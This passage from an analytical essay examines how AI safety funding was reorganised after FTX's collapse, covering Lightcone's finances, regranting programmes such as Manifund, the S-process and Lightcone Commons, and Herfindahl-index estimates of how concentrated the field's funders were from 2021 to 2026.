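Moskovitz's position is understandable, since he is entitled to decide what he pays for and he wanted other donors to fund the work he was leaving. He said that a second large funder had seemed to be on its way when FTX appeared, and that he had become fixated on the lack of one again after FTX failed. But excluding broad areas had a real drawback, because Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer fund a project in those areas however good they thought it was. Moskovitz also accepted that his decisions had made some of the staff more reluctant to speak or act freely, which he said he had not intended.

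Good Ventures later reopened some areas. In October 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger said it would again consider work on whether AI systems have moral status. That December, Habryka reported that Lightcone still could not get a grant.

### Living on SFF and public donations

Lightcone had begun cutting back before Good Ventures withdrew. During 2023 it cut its annual spending from about $8 million to about $3 million. It survived that year partly because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of Ripple, each gave $1 million. Both made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, the same industry as FTX, the funder Lightcone had just lost. For part of 2024 Lightcone cut staff pay by half on average. Habryka gave up his salary entirely, after donating about $300,000 of his own money at the end of 2023.

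SFF could not fill the gap by itself. Its advisers must stand aside when they are too close to an applicant, and about half of them usually did so for Lightcone. Half of whatever the rest recommended then went to repaying Tallinn's advance. Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone had access to a sixth of its 2022 funding. This assumes that three funders had each given a third, that two of them had gone, and that repayments took half of the remaining third.

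He couldn't easily make up the difference commercially either. LessWrong cost more than $1 million, and advertising would have brought in only $40,000, based on about 20 million page views a year at about $2 per thousand views.

In late 2024, with about $200,000 in the bank, Lightcone asked the public for $3 million. The appeal worked. Donations over the following year, including grants from SFF and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, almost exactly covered the $3.1 million that Lightcone needed in 2025:

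| Where the donations went in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs beyond its income from events | $0.4M |
| Interest postponed from 2024 | $1M |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7M |

Lighthaven nearly paid for itself, with income of $3.2 million and costs of $3.6 million. LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors as the year before. Lightcone also built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

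In December 2025 Lightcone appealed again. It needed $2 million to continue as before and hoped for $3 million. With less than $1.4 million it expected to close and sell Lighthaven. SFF offered to add 12.5% to other people's donations, up to $325,000. Lightcone had applied for 25%, but half of that went towards the advance. The appeal's final total is unclear, but Lightcone stayed open and later launched Lightcone Commons, a funding programme.

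One critic argued that LessWrong could run on far less than Lightcone spent. In late 2024, Lightcone budgeted about $120,000 a year for hosting and software, and $1.4 million for six core staff, who also worked on other projects. Habryka replied that an earlier version of LessWrong had kept its servers and moderators but died out surprisingly quickly because nobody was developing it. That is a good reason to pay some developers, but it doesn't show how many the site needs.

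### How far the case applies to other grantees

Some of Lightcone's troubles have causes other than its dependence on a few funders. It owns a hotel with a $1 million annual interest bill, and it had to settle a lawsuit with FTX's estate. Few other grantees had either problem. Lightcone also had unusual ways to recover. Unlike a mathematician who loses a grant for alignment theory, it could appeal to the readers of its own website and rent out its venue.

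Lightcone also depends on Tallinn more than a list of its donors would suggest. He is the main donor behind SFF, holds the loan on Lighthaven, and helped pay for the settlement. If he lost his fortune or lost interest in Lightcone, the organization would lose much of its income and could also have to deal with a new lender.

Any grantee in the field could lose funding the way Lightcone lost Open Philanthropy's support. Good Ventures was solvent, and several of the staff who knew Lightcone's work valued it, but neither fact helped once the donors had decided to leave the area. A second donor of the same size would have protected Lightcone only if that donor did not share Moskovitz's objections. Lightcone needed funders with different views as well as different sources of money.

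Habryka expected employees of AI companies to be the next large source of money. In December 2025 he estimated a chance of about 35% that Anthropic would go public in 2026, and thought its employees might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of that year. He also described Lightcone's stance towards the AI companies as relatively adversarial, so if these employees become its main donors, Lightcone will again depend on people whose work it criticises.

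## Funders and regranting programmes created since the collapse

Lightcone replaced part of its lost funding by appealing to the public. Since 2022 several people, including Lightcone staff, have also started new programmes to fund AI safety. Some bring in donors who had not funded the field before. Others mostly let new people decide how to spend money from Jaan Tallinn or Dustin Moskovitz, who were already the field's largest donors.

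### Manifund

Austin Chen, previously of the prediction-market site Manifold Markets, founded Manifund in 2023 and took its regranting model from the Future Fund. The programme began with about $2 million. Manifund had raised $2.25 million for 2025 when it announced that year's first ten regrantors, each with a budget of at least $100,000. This total is just over 2% of what the Future Fund set aside for regranting, though the Future Fund covered many causes and Manifund's 2025 regrantors all work on AI safety.

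Manifund's regrantors include Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Joel Becker of METR. Manifund looks for people who have spotted good projects early and can spend at least five hours a month on grants, and it tries to cover different cities, subjects and employers. It mostly avoids people who already make grants, since they could often fund a good project without Manifund's help. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview Philanthropy. Longview rarely considers grants under $200,000, and a personal budget lets O'Gara make small or unusual grants that Longview might not want to endorse.

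A typical regrant is $5,000 to $50,000. The regrantor decides alone, and Manifund's website shows the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. Staff review each grant before paying it and can veto it for any reason, but Manifund promises to defer strongly to the regrantor's judgement. An urgent grant can reach the recipient's bank account in less than a week. Manifund also says that its regrantors, unlike the Future Fund's, have the money to back their promises.

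Publishing the reasons for a grant can help the grantee raise money elsewhere. Two early regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, commented publicly on Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Manifund thinks their comments probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. SFF recommended $276,000 for the group in 2025 and about $829,000 in 2026, more than a third of it conditional on matching donations. Timaeus might have raised as much anyway, but a public endorsement from a known researcher is clearly useful to a group with no track record.

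People who defended the Future Fund's decision to keep its regrantors' names secret expected that naming regrantors publicly would bring them too many requests and too much flattery. Manifund has kept its regrantors' names public and still finds people willing to do the job, so these problems seem bearable, at least with small budgets. Openness does rule out some grants, and Manifund advises regrantors to send any that shouldn't be made public to another funder.

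Manifund wants its regrantors to fund projects that Open Philanthropy hasn't noticed or can't support. It therefore discourages grants to organisations that have already raised more than $1 million. When Hubinger gave money to the training programme MATS, Manifund would have preferred that he fund the people he was mentoring there, who had less money and were harder for other funders to find.

The regrantors are still close to the organisations that large funders support. Hobbhahn, Becker and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project all work for groups that SFF funded in 2026. Hobbhahn was a Manifund grantee before he became a regrantor, as were Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch, and Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI. Choosing regrantors from these organisations and past grantees is a sensible way to find people with good judgement, but it draws new decision-makers from a group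 that existing funders already know well.

Manifund also brings in some new money. It pitches regranting to people who give away at least $50,000 a year and worry about AI but don't have time to study the field. They can pay into the whole programme, increase one regrantor's budget or nominate a regrantor of their own. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an overview from mid-2026, Manifund distributed about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025 with the equivalent of one full-time employee. The total exceeds the regranting budget because other donors also make grants through the site.

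### The S-process

SFF predates the collapse, but several newer programmes have borrowed its method, the S-process ("S" for simulation). Each grant evaluator, called a recommender, estimates how valuable it would be to give a project its first dollars, then the next dollars, and so on. The donor makes similar estimates for the recommenders to decide how much money each should distribute. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to distribute the money. The recommenders discuss the results, change their estimates and run the simulation again, and the donor can make final adjustments.

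Suppose Ana and Ben have $200,000 each. Projects X and Y could each use $200,000, and Z needs $100,000. Ana and Ben rate every $100,000 out of ten:

| Use of the money | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, first $100,000 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| X, second $100,000 | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Y, first $100,000 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Y, second $100,000 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Z, only $100,000 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to X, then Ben gives $100,000 to Z. Ana next gives X a second $100,000, and Ben gives Y its first. A committee that ranked the options by average score would have given X and Y $200,000 each and Z nothing. Under the S-process, Z gets $100,000 because one person with a budget thinks it is excellent.

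In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran three panels, a main one and two others focused on fairness and freedom. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that the freedom panel supplied AI Safety Camp's entire $200,000, and the other two recommended nothing for the camp. SFF also adds an artificial recommender, which uses the average of everyone's estimates and so favours projects with broad support. About three quarters of the $919,000 for FAR.AI came through this artificial recommender.

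The donor still has a lot of control. SFF had expected the freedom panel to distribute $2 million to $4 million, but it ended up with about $14 million, nearly as much as the main panel, which had twice as many members. Although SFF used a varied group of decision-makers in that round and the one before, Tallinn was the only donor in both, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

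### Lightspeed Grants

Lightcone's Oliver Habryka, who had made grants for both SFF and the LTFF, thought funders took too long and asked for too much paperwork. He also complained about "donor chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will pay for a project first. In mid-2023 his team launched Lightspeed Grants to fix these problems, with $5 million and Tallinn as its main donor. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* invited requests for $5,000 to $5 million, on a form meant to take one or two hours.

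About five evaluators each ranked the projects by preference. If four of them each gave the same project $1,000, the software charged each one $250 and refunded the other $750. The evaluators spent the refunds on their next choices, and the software repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund. Donors could therefore commit to a project without worrying that they would pay for it twice, or that each would leave it to the others.

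Most applicants were to hear within 60 days. Those who needed a faster answer could ask for a "venture grant" and hear within 14 days, because some individuals had budgets to fund projects before the round ended. The evaluators would later judge those early grants and raise or cut the budgets of the people who had made them.

Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, almost twice its original budget, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund included them in its own announcement at Tallinn's request. The programme made decisions faster and brought in other evaluators, but most of the money came from an existing donor to the field.

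### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to run a similar process every three months for anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The platform had decided that round's grants by November.

Donors who like the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor with $10 million would give a project at most $90,000, and another with $5 million would give it at most $150,000. They share the first $90,000 two to one, so the larger donor pays $60,000 and the smaller one $30,000. The smaller donor then pays the remaining $60,000.

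A commenter objected that applicants might wait two to five months for an answer. Habryka replied that the average should be nearer two months after the first round, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027. Donors can also give individuals budgets to pay projects immediately. If one of these individuals gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project refills that person's budget. The individuals can take more risks because they get the money back whenever the wider group agrees with them.

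Nobody can veto another donor's grant. This protects unpopular ideas better than the Future Fund's system did, where staff could refuse any regrant. It is also riskier, because one enthusiastic donor can fund a project even if most evaluators think it is harmful and argue against it.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors distribute on their advice, and Lightcone charges another 3%. On $20 million of grants, the evaluators would receive up to $400,000 and Lightcone up to $600,000, though large donors pay lower rates. This income makes Lightcone, which designed the system, slightly less dependent on grants.

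At least four of the first seven confirmed evaluators had previously chosen grants for SFF or the LTFF. One is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he had taken part in SFF's process four times. Another is Elizabeth Van Nostrand, the blogger who tried to return her unspent FTX money. Donors can bring their own evaluators, but Habryka decides who else can join.

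Donors can withdraw at any time before a round ends. Once they lock in their choices, they have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't. A grantee therefore depends on a donor's promise for a couple of months at most, whereas some Future Fund grantees were relying on promises for 2023 or 2024 when FTX failed.

### Two donors behind several programmes

Tallinn offered the first Lightcone Commons round $10 million if other donors gave another $10 million. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. The LTFF, which was about to close, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Caleb Parikh also runs, each planned to give about $2 million. Two anonymous donors promised at least $5 million between them, and two named individuals promised about $300,000.

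On these figures, Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied more than 60% of the money. Their contributions also depended on each other. The other donors pledged about $9.3 million, slightly too little to meet Tallinn's condition without Moskovitz. If Moskovitz had pulled out and nobody had replaced him, the round could have lost $15 million rather than only his $5 million.

Tallinn and Moskovitz also both funded the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF expected to distribute $63.6 million in that round, more than twice its highest earlier estimate. The published grants total about $34 million from Tallinn, including $9 million that depends on matching donations, and $29 million from Moskovitz. About 70 of the roughly 115 grants are attributed to both men, and none to Moskovitz alone.

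This gave SFF a large new donor but did not give the field one, because Moskovitz was already Coefficient Giving's main donor. Some of his money now reaches grantees through SFF. His largest sum on the list, $3,011,000, is for Lightcone, which Habryka said still could not get a grant from Good Ventures in December 2025. Moskovitz also gave money to AI Safety Camp, which Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2023.

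Moskovitz may have changed his mind about these groups, or he may have been willing to follow SFF's recommenders where he wouldn't follow Coefficient Giving's staff. Either way, these grantees benefited from having a second way to reach the same donor. This kind of diversity is valuable, but it won't help them if Moskovitz loses his fortune or stops giving.

Having two funders can also make a group's funding look more secure than it is. Dovetail, which works on the theory of intelligent agents, received $1 million from Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn. If Moskovitz left, Dovetail would lose 98% of this funding. Apollo Research received $306,000 from Moskovitz and $9,000 from Tallinn.

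The overlap extends to funds that seem unconnected to either man. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, with more than $10 million in total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two foundations among the fund's other supporters.

Donors who never fund the same grant may still lose money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on his draft thought the chance was "not that low". The concern is reasonable because Tallinn and Moskovitz both took part in Anthropic's first funding round, although outsiders don't know how much of their wealth is at stake.

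### The Tactical Opportunities Fund and Longview

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023. It pools money from several donors and tries to fill urgent gaps quickly. The *Bulletin* reports that it raised $30 million over three years, close to what the Future Fund promised to AI safety in about five months of 2022. The fund adds a decision-maker and probably some donors who are new to the field, but it is unclear how many. It makes some grants through Manifund, so adding the two organisations' totals would count some money twice.

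Longview Philanthropy predates the collapse. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded it in 2018, and in 2022 it received the Future Fund's largest grant. It mainly advises wealthy people on their giving, but also runs pooled funds such as the Frontier AI Fund and the Digital Minds Fund, which covers questions about whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. By the *Bulletin*'s estimate, it could direct $350 million in 2026.

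Longview probably does more than any other programme here to bring in wealthy new donors. However, those donors rely on the same 13 or so staff for advice, so a researcher whose approach the staff dislike may find it hard to reach any of the donors.

Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), which is now closing, was the reverse of the Future Fund's regranting programme, in which many people chose how to spend one funder's money. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 people gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025, or about $700 each, and that Longview's grantmakers chose where the money went. Losing any single donor would hardly have affected the fund, but it was small, equal to only about 2.5% of what Longview directed to AI safety that year.

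### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's Alignment Project brings in donors and decision-makers from outside philanthropy. Its budget has grown from just over £15 million at launch to £27 million. Government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia support it, as do Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences are also partners, so the project's backers overlap somewhat with the other funders.

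The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed each proposal for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. They shortlisted 101 and helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then studied the full proposals and chose 60, about 7.5% of the applications.

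The winners include people whom the field's usual funders might not have found. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on designing rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. The programme also covers mathematics and learning theory, which matters because alignment theory was probably the research area most exposed to FTX's collapse.

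The government programme's two-stage review takes longer than getting a grant from Manifund, and a newcomer who needs a few months' rent is unlikely to be chosen over a team of professors. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the programme's funding, and a company has reasons to prefer research that doesn't threaten its business. Independent reviewers reduce the risk that this influences individual grants, but OpenAI can still choose not to contribute again.

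| Programme | Started | Main source of money | Who decides | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regranting | 2023 | Individual donors | Named regrantors | Deciders and some donors |
| Lightspeed Grants | 2023 | Mostly Tallinn | About five evaluators | Deciders |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | 2023 | Several donors | Zhang's fund | A decider and probably donors |
| Longview's AI funds and advice | Longview began in 2018 | Wealthy donors | Longview's staff and the donors | Both |
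| Alignment Project | 2025 | Governments, companies and philanthropists | Reviewers and a board | Both |
| Lightcone Commons | 2026 | Mostly Tallinn and Moskovitz | Evaluators and donors | Deciders and perhaps a few donors |

### What the collapse prompted

Manifund, Lightspeed and the Tactical Opportunities Fund all began within about a year of FTX's failure. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and public interest in AI risk grew quickly afterwards, so the starting dates alone can't show whether the three were created in response to the collapse, to that growing interest, or to both.

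The founders' reasons are better evidence. When Habryka launched Lightspeed, he cited slow funders, donor chicken and the recent rise in concern about AI, which he expected would leave many people looking for somewhere to give. He didn't mention FTX, although Lightcone had just lost its own FTX funding and he knew how hard it was to replace. Manifund explicitly credits the Future Fund, but for an idea that the Future Fund's staff had liked before the collapse. Chen might have copied the idea even if FTX had survived, though regrantors with $100,000 each would have mattered much less alongside a $100 million programme.

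Most of the new money is even harder to connect with FTX. Longview's giving more than doubled in 2025, three years after the collapse, and the Alignment Project opened the same year. Rapid progress in AI more likely explains both, and it has also made some potential donors much richer. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argued in September that the next large wave of safety funding depended on AI companies going public, which Anthropic has since done.

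Losing large funders may have had more influence on the conditions attached to grants. In 2025 SFF began offering part of its support as matching pledges, which it pays only if a grantee finds other donors. Applicants who accepted this got a boost in the S-process. The pledges came to $9.7 million, about 28% of the funding SFF recommended that year, and one of their stated purposes was to make grantees more independent of SFF. FTX's failure and Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 were both obvious reasons to want that independence.

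## How concentrated AI safety funding was before and after

The AI safety field relies much more on Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, than on SFF, which wants its grantees to rely on it less. If the Future Fund reduced the field's dependence on Open Philanthropy and its collapse restored it, Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding should have fallen in 2022 and then risen again. The published figures allow a rough test of this.

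### How to count effective funders

The largest funder's share is the simplest measure of concentration, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the money comes from one rival or from twenty. The Herfindahl index does. It is the sum of the squares of all the funders' shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The effective number of funders is 1/H, the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same H. For two equal funders, H is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the effective number is 2. If one funder gives 90% of the money and ten others give 1% each, H is 0.811 and the effective number is about 1.2, even though there are eleven funders.

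McAleese estimates that Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of the $111.2 million total in 2024, or 57%. The square of that share is 0.327. The squared shares of SFF ($13.2 million), the US National Science Foundation ($10 million) and a one-off OpenAI grant programme ($9.9 million) add 0.030, and those of the five smaller entries add 0.004. The index is therefore about 0.36, or 2.8 effective funders.

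The result depends mostly on the largest funder's share. If that share is 70%, the effective number of funders can't be more than about two, however many small donors divide up the rest. Missing a few small donors therefore has little effect on the estimate, but an error in Open Philanthropy's total can change it a lot.

### The missing figures for 2021 and 2022

Open Philanthropy's annual reviews for 2021 and 2022 give no total for AI. Karnofsky and Berger reported more than $400 million in grants across all causes for 2021 in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, and Berger reported more than $650 million for 2022.

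Open Philanthropy promised almost $52 million through three grants in 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists $38.9 million for a Georgetown University think tank that studies security and new technology. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* lists $12 million for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists about $1 million for four doctoral students. The true total for the year must be higher, because Karnofsky and Berger also mention major grants to Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, and to MIT.

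Open Philanthropy's grant records list 47 grants in its AI risk category for 2022, worth about $72 million. The largest after the $14.5 million for deep learning projects were $13.3 million to MIT for research on trends in AI and computing and $10.7 million to Redwood. About $12 million of the total dates from November and December, when Open Philanthropy was already replacing FTX money.

A reasonable guess for SFF's AI giving in 2022 is $10 million. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, SFF reports on its website that it has given about $216 million to date, $173 million of it in 2023 or later, which leaves about $43 million across all causes for 2019 to 2022. The LTFF was spending about $9 million a year. If about two thirds of that went to AI, as McAleese estimated for 2023, its AI spending was about $6 million.

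The table gives AI safety funding in millions of dollars. Most figures for 2023 and 2024 are McAleese's, and most for 2025 are from the Bulletin. Macroscopic is a Swiss grantmaker, and the Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants.

| Funder | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | over 52 | 72 | 46 | 64 | 409 |
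| Future Fund | none | 32 | none | none | none |
| SFF | not known | about 10 | 30 | 13 | 35 |
| LTFF | not known | about 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Longview Philanthropy | not known | not known | not known | under 30 | 60 |
| Macroscopic | not known | not known | not known | not known | 30 |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | none | none | not known | not known | about 15 |
| Schmidt Sciences | not known | not known | not known | not known | 10 |
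| Future of Life Institute | not known | not known | not known | 5 | 7 |
| Manifund | none | none | not known | 1.5 | 6 |
| US National Science Foundation | not known | not known | 10 | 10 | not known |
| AI companies' grants to outsiders | not known | not known | not known | 13 | not known |

### What the collapse changed

In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave 60% of the money from the four funders with a figure for that year, and the Future Fund gave 27%, which makes 2.3 effective funders. Without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 82% and the effective number 1.5. These results don't depend much on the guess for SFF, since any amount between $5 million and $15 million gives an effective number of 2.1 to 2.4 with the Future Fund and 1.3 to 1.6 without it.

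| Year | Funders counted | Open Philanthropy's share | Effective funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy, Future Fund, SFF, LTFF | 60% | 2.3 |
| 2022, without the Future Fund | Open Philanthropy, SFF, LTFF | 82% | 1.5 |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy, SFF, LTFF | 57% | 2.1 |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy, SFF, LTFF | 79% | 1.5 |
| 2024 | All in McAleese's estimate | 57% | 2.8 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, SFF, LTFF | 92% | 1.2 |
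| 2025 | All eight with a 2025 sum in the Bulletin's main table | 72% | 1.8 |

Among the same three funders, AI safety funding was about as concentrated in 2024 as it would have been in 2022 without the Future Fund. The claim that the field returned to dependence on Open Philanthropy is therefore roughly right, but the field had depended on it throughout. Even in the Future Fund's only year, Open Philanthropy gave more than twice as much to AI safety as the Future Fund did.

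AI safety funding was probably at least as concentrated in 2021 as in 2022. Even if SFF had given $20 million to AI that year (almost half of what it gave to all causes from 2019 to 2022) and the LTFF had given $5 million, Open Philanthropy would still have supplied more than two thirds of the three funders' money. The effective number of funders would then have been below two.

A longer-lived Future Fund could have reduced this concentration, but by less than its size suggests. If it had kept giving $32 million every five months, it would have given about $77 million a year, slightly more than Open Philanthropy. The effective number of funders would still have been only 2.4, because the field would have had two very large funders and little other funding.

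### Why the years are hard to compare

Open Philanthropy's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding roughly doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its giving appears to have grown more than sixfold over that period, but much of that increase comes from a change of definition.

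McAleese's $63.6 million for 2024 is probably a fair total for the grants that Open Philanthropy filed under AI risk. Added to McAleese's earlier total of $336 million, it comes to about $400 million, which is close to the running total of over $450 million in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a page from before the renaming. Most of the difference between $63.6 million and $168 million therefore probably went to work filed under other headings, such as training and community building.

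Replacing $63.6 million with $168 million in McAleese's table raises Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 78% and lowers the effective number from 2.8 to 1.6. The table also omits Longview, which directed up to $30 million in 2024. Adding the full $30 million lowers the share to 68% and raises the effective number to 2.0. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million for 2025 gives a share of 69% and an effective number of 2.0, so concentration probably changed little between 2024 and 2025.

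The share could be much lower if the field is larger than any of these lists suggest. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. This implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, and $168 million would be 22% to 37% of that. However, the same article describes funding from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding. The larger total probably includes policy work, which the $168 million leaves out, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a reliable share.

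Multi-year grants also distort the annual figures. The three grants from 2021 cover three to five years each. Spread evenly over those years, they come to about $16 million a year instead of $52 million in 2021.

Some money appears twice in the table. According to McAleese, Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and a quarter of the funding for the National Science Foundation's programme. Crediting that quarter to Open Philanthropy would reduce the 2024 effective number from 2.8 to 2.6. The companies' AI Safety Fund and Manifund also pass on some money from other funders listed.

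The latest figures are the least certain. Coefficient Giving adds grants to its database months after making them, and sometimes changes their dates. The Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no annual totals, so its $15 million is an estimate. Manifund's funding database, Trace, contains similar estimates, which Manifund calls best guesses for funders that don't report their donations.

The index also depends on whether it counts donors or the people who choose grants. Coefficient Giving directed about $1 billion across all causes in 2025, and more than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If AI grants had the same mix of donors, Good Ventures supplied about 58% of the money in the Bulletin's table, and the effective number of donors was roughly 2.7. But Coefficient Giving's staff chose or recommended grants worth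 72% of the total.

### SFF, governments and companies

SFF gave $30 million in 2023, about two thirds as much as Open Philanthropy, which is a good reason to doubt that the field immediately went back to relying on Open Philanthropy alone. The effective number was almost as high that year as in 2022. SFF's apparent fall to $13 million in 2024 may also be misleading. McAleese counted a round worth about $20 million across all causes, but SFF's own total for the year is $41 million. If two thirds of that went to AI, as in the round McAleese counted, SFF gave about $27 million to AI.

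This was real diversity, though it depended on Tallinn. SFF's 2026 total is less independent because Moskovitz provided almost half of its main round.

Government and company grants made more difference in 2024. They came to about $23 million, or 21% of McAleese's total, and without them the effective number would have been 1.8 instead of 2.8. Some of this money was temporary. OpenAI's $9.9 million came from a single programme, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* says the companies' joint AI Safety Fund appears to be winding down. The UK's Alignment Project and newer company programmes have since added money. In October 2026, for example, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents, which will support experiments but not researchers' living costs.

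The companies also pay their own safety teams. McAleese's central estimate of this spending was $32 million a year across four companies. Adding $8 million for each to the 2024 table raises the effective number to 4.3. Including this spending makes sense for research as a whole, but an independent researcher can get the money only by taking a job at one of the companies, which decide what their employees work on.

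### The OpenAI Foundation and other new donors

The Bulletin expects funders to give far more in 2026. Its estimates mix targets, commitments and extrapolations from the first part of the year:

| Funder | Expected in 2026, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 |
| SFF | 64 |
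| Lightcone Commons | 45 |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | about 10 |
| Manifund | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 4 |

On these estimates, Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54% and the effective number rises to 3.0, higher than in any earlier year. These figures could still change, since the Bulletin has revised its estimates since mid-year, cutting Longview's from $350 million to $200 million and raising Lightcone Commons's from $20 million to $45 million.

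The OpenAI Foundation is the largest new funder, and its spending on AI safety is the most uncertain. It is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its work on what it calls AI resilience. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Resilience includes the safety of AI models, but also defences against biological and computer attacks and the effects of AI on young people. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62% and the effective number of funders 2.4.

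If the money arrives, the foundation will be independent of Moskovitz and Tuna, but its wealth will depend on OpenAI. It has no public application process for AI safety researchers. Macroscopic may also depend partly on an AI company, because it invested in Anthropic in the same round as FTX, under its old name, the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

The Astralis Foundation is smaller but looks more independent. It pools money from more than a dozen donors, says none of them dominates, and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. It mainly supports work in Asia and Europe and does not accept unsolicited applications.

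These new donors reduce Coefficient Giving's share, but if it stopped funding its grantees, they could not support them the way it supported the Future Fund's. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's AI budget was more than twice the Future Fund's. In 2026, the second-largest funder expects to give about a quarter as much as Coefficient Giving, and all the others combined expect to give about $850 million. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone. Most of its money still comes from a single source, Good Ventures. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* puts Good Ventures' expected AI grants for the year at around $1 billion.

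### Does concentration change what researchers study?

A funder as big as Open Philanthropy can delay or speed up an entire kind of research when its staff change their minds. The best evidence is technical safety research, which Open Philanthropy says it was slow to recognise had become more valuable as AI models grew more capable. It then raised its technical grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving. That $111 million increase is as large as McAleese's total for the whole field in 2024.

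Part of this shift would probably have happened anyway, because the better models that led the funder to change its mind also gave researchers more to study. Other funders also limited the harm from the delay. Coefficient Giving was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had supported some technical work before Open Philanthropy expanded.

Differences in funding bars also suggest that funding is concentrated. Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the AI safety grants that only just meet Good Ventures' bar. One reason is that Good Ventures declines some good projects, including work by certain conservative groups on AI policy. One of SFF's recommenders estimated that organisations in areas Good Ventures had left faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's 2024 round. If there were many independent funders, others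 would fund the best of these projects and the gap would shrink. Both estimates come from people encouraging others to donate, so they may be somewhat high, but they suggest that one donor's exclusions change which work goes ahead.

Relying on one donor can also limit a policy group's work. A right-of-centre group is more persuasive when its funders are right-of-centre, as is a European group when its funders are European. Coefficient Giving adds that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding from any one source. If a group won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each new dollar from someone else lets it accept another from Good Ventures.

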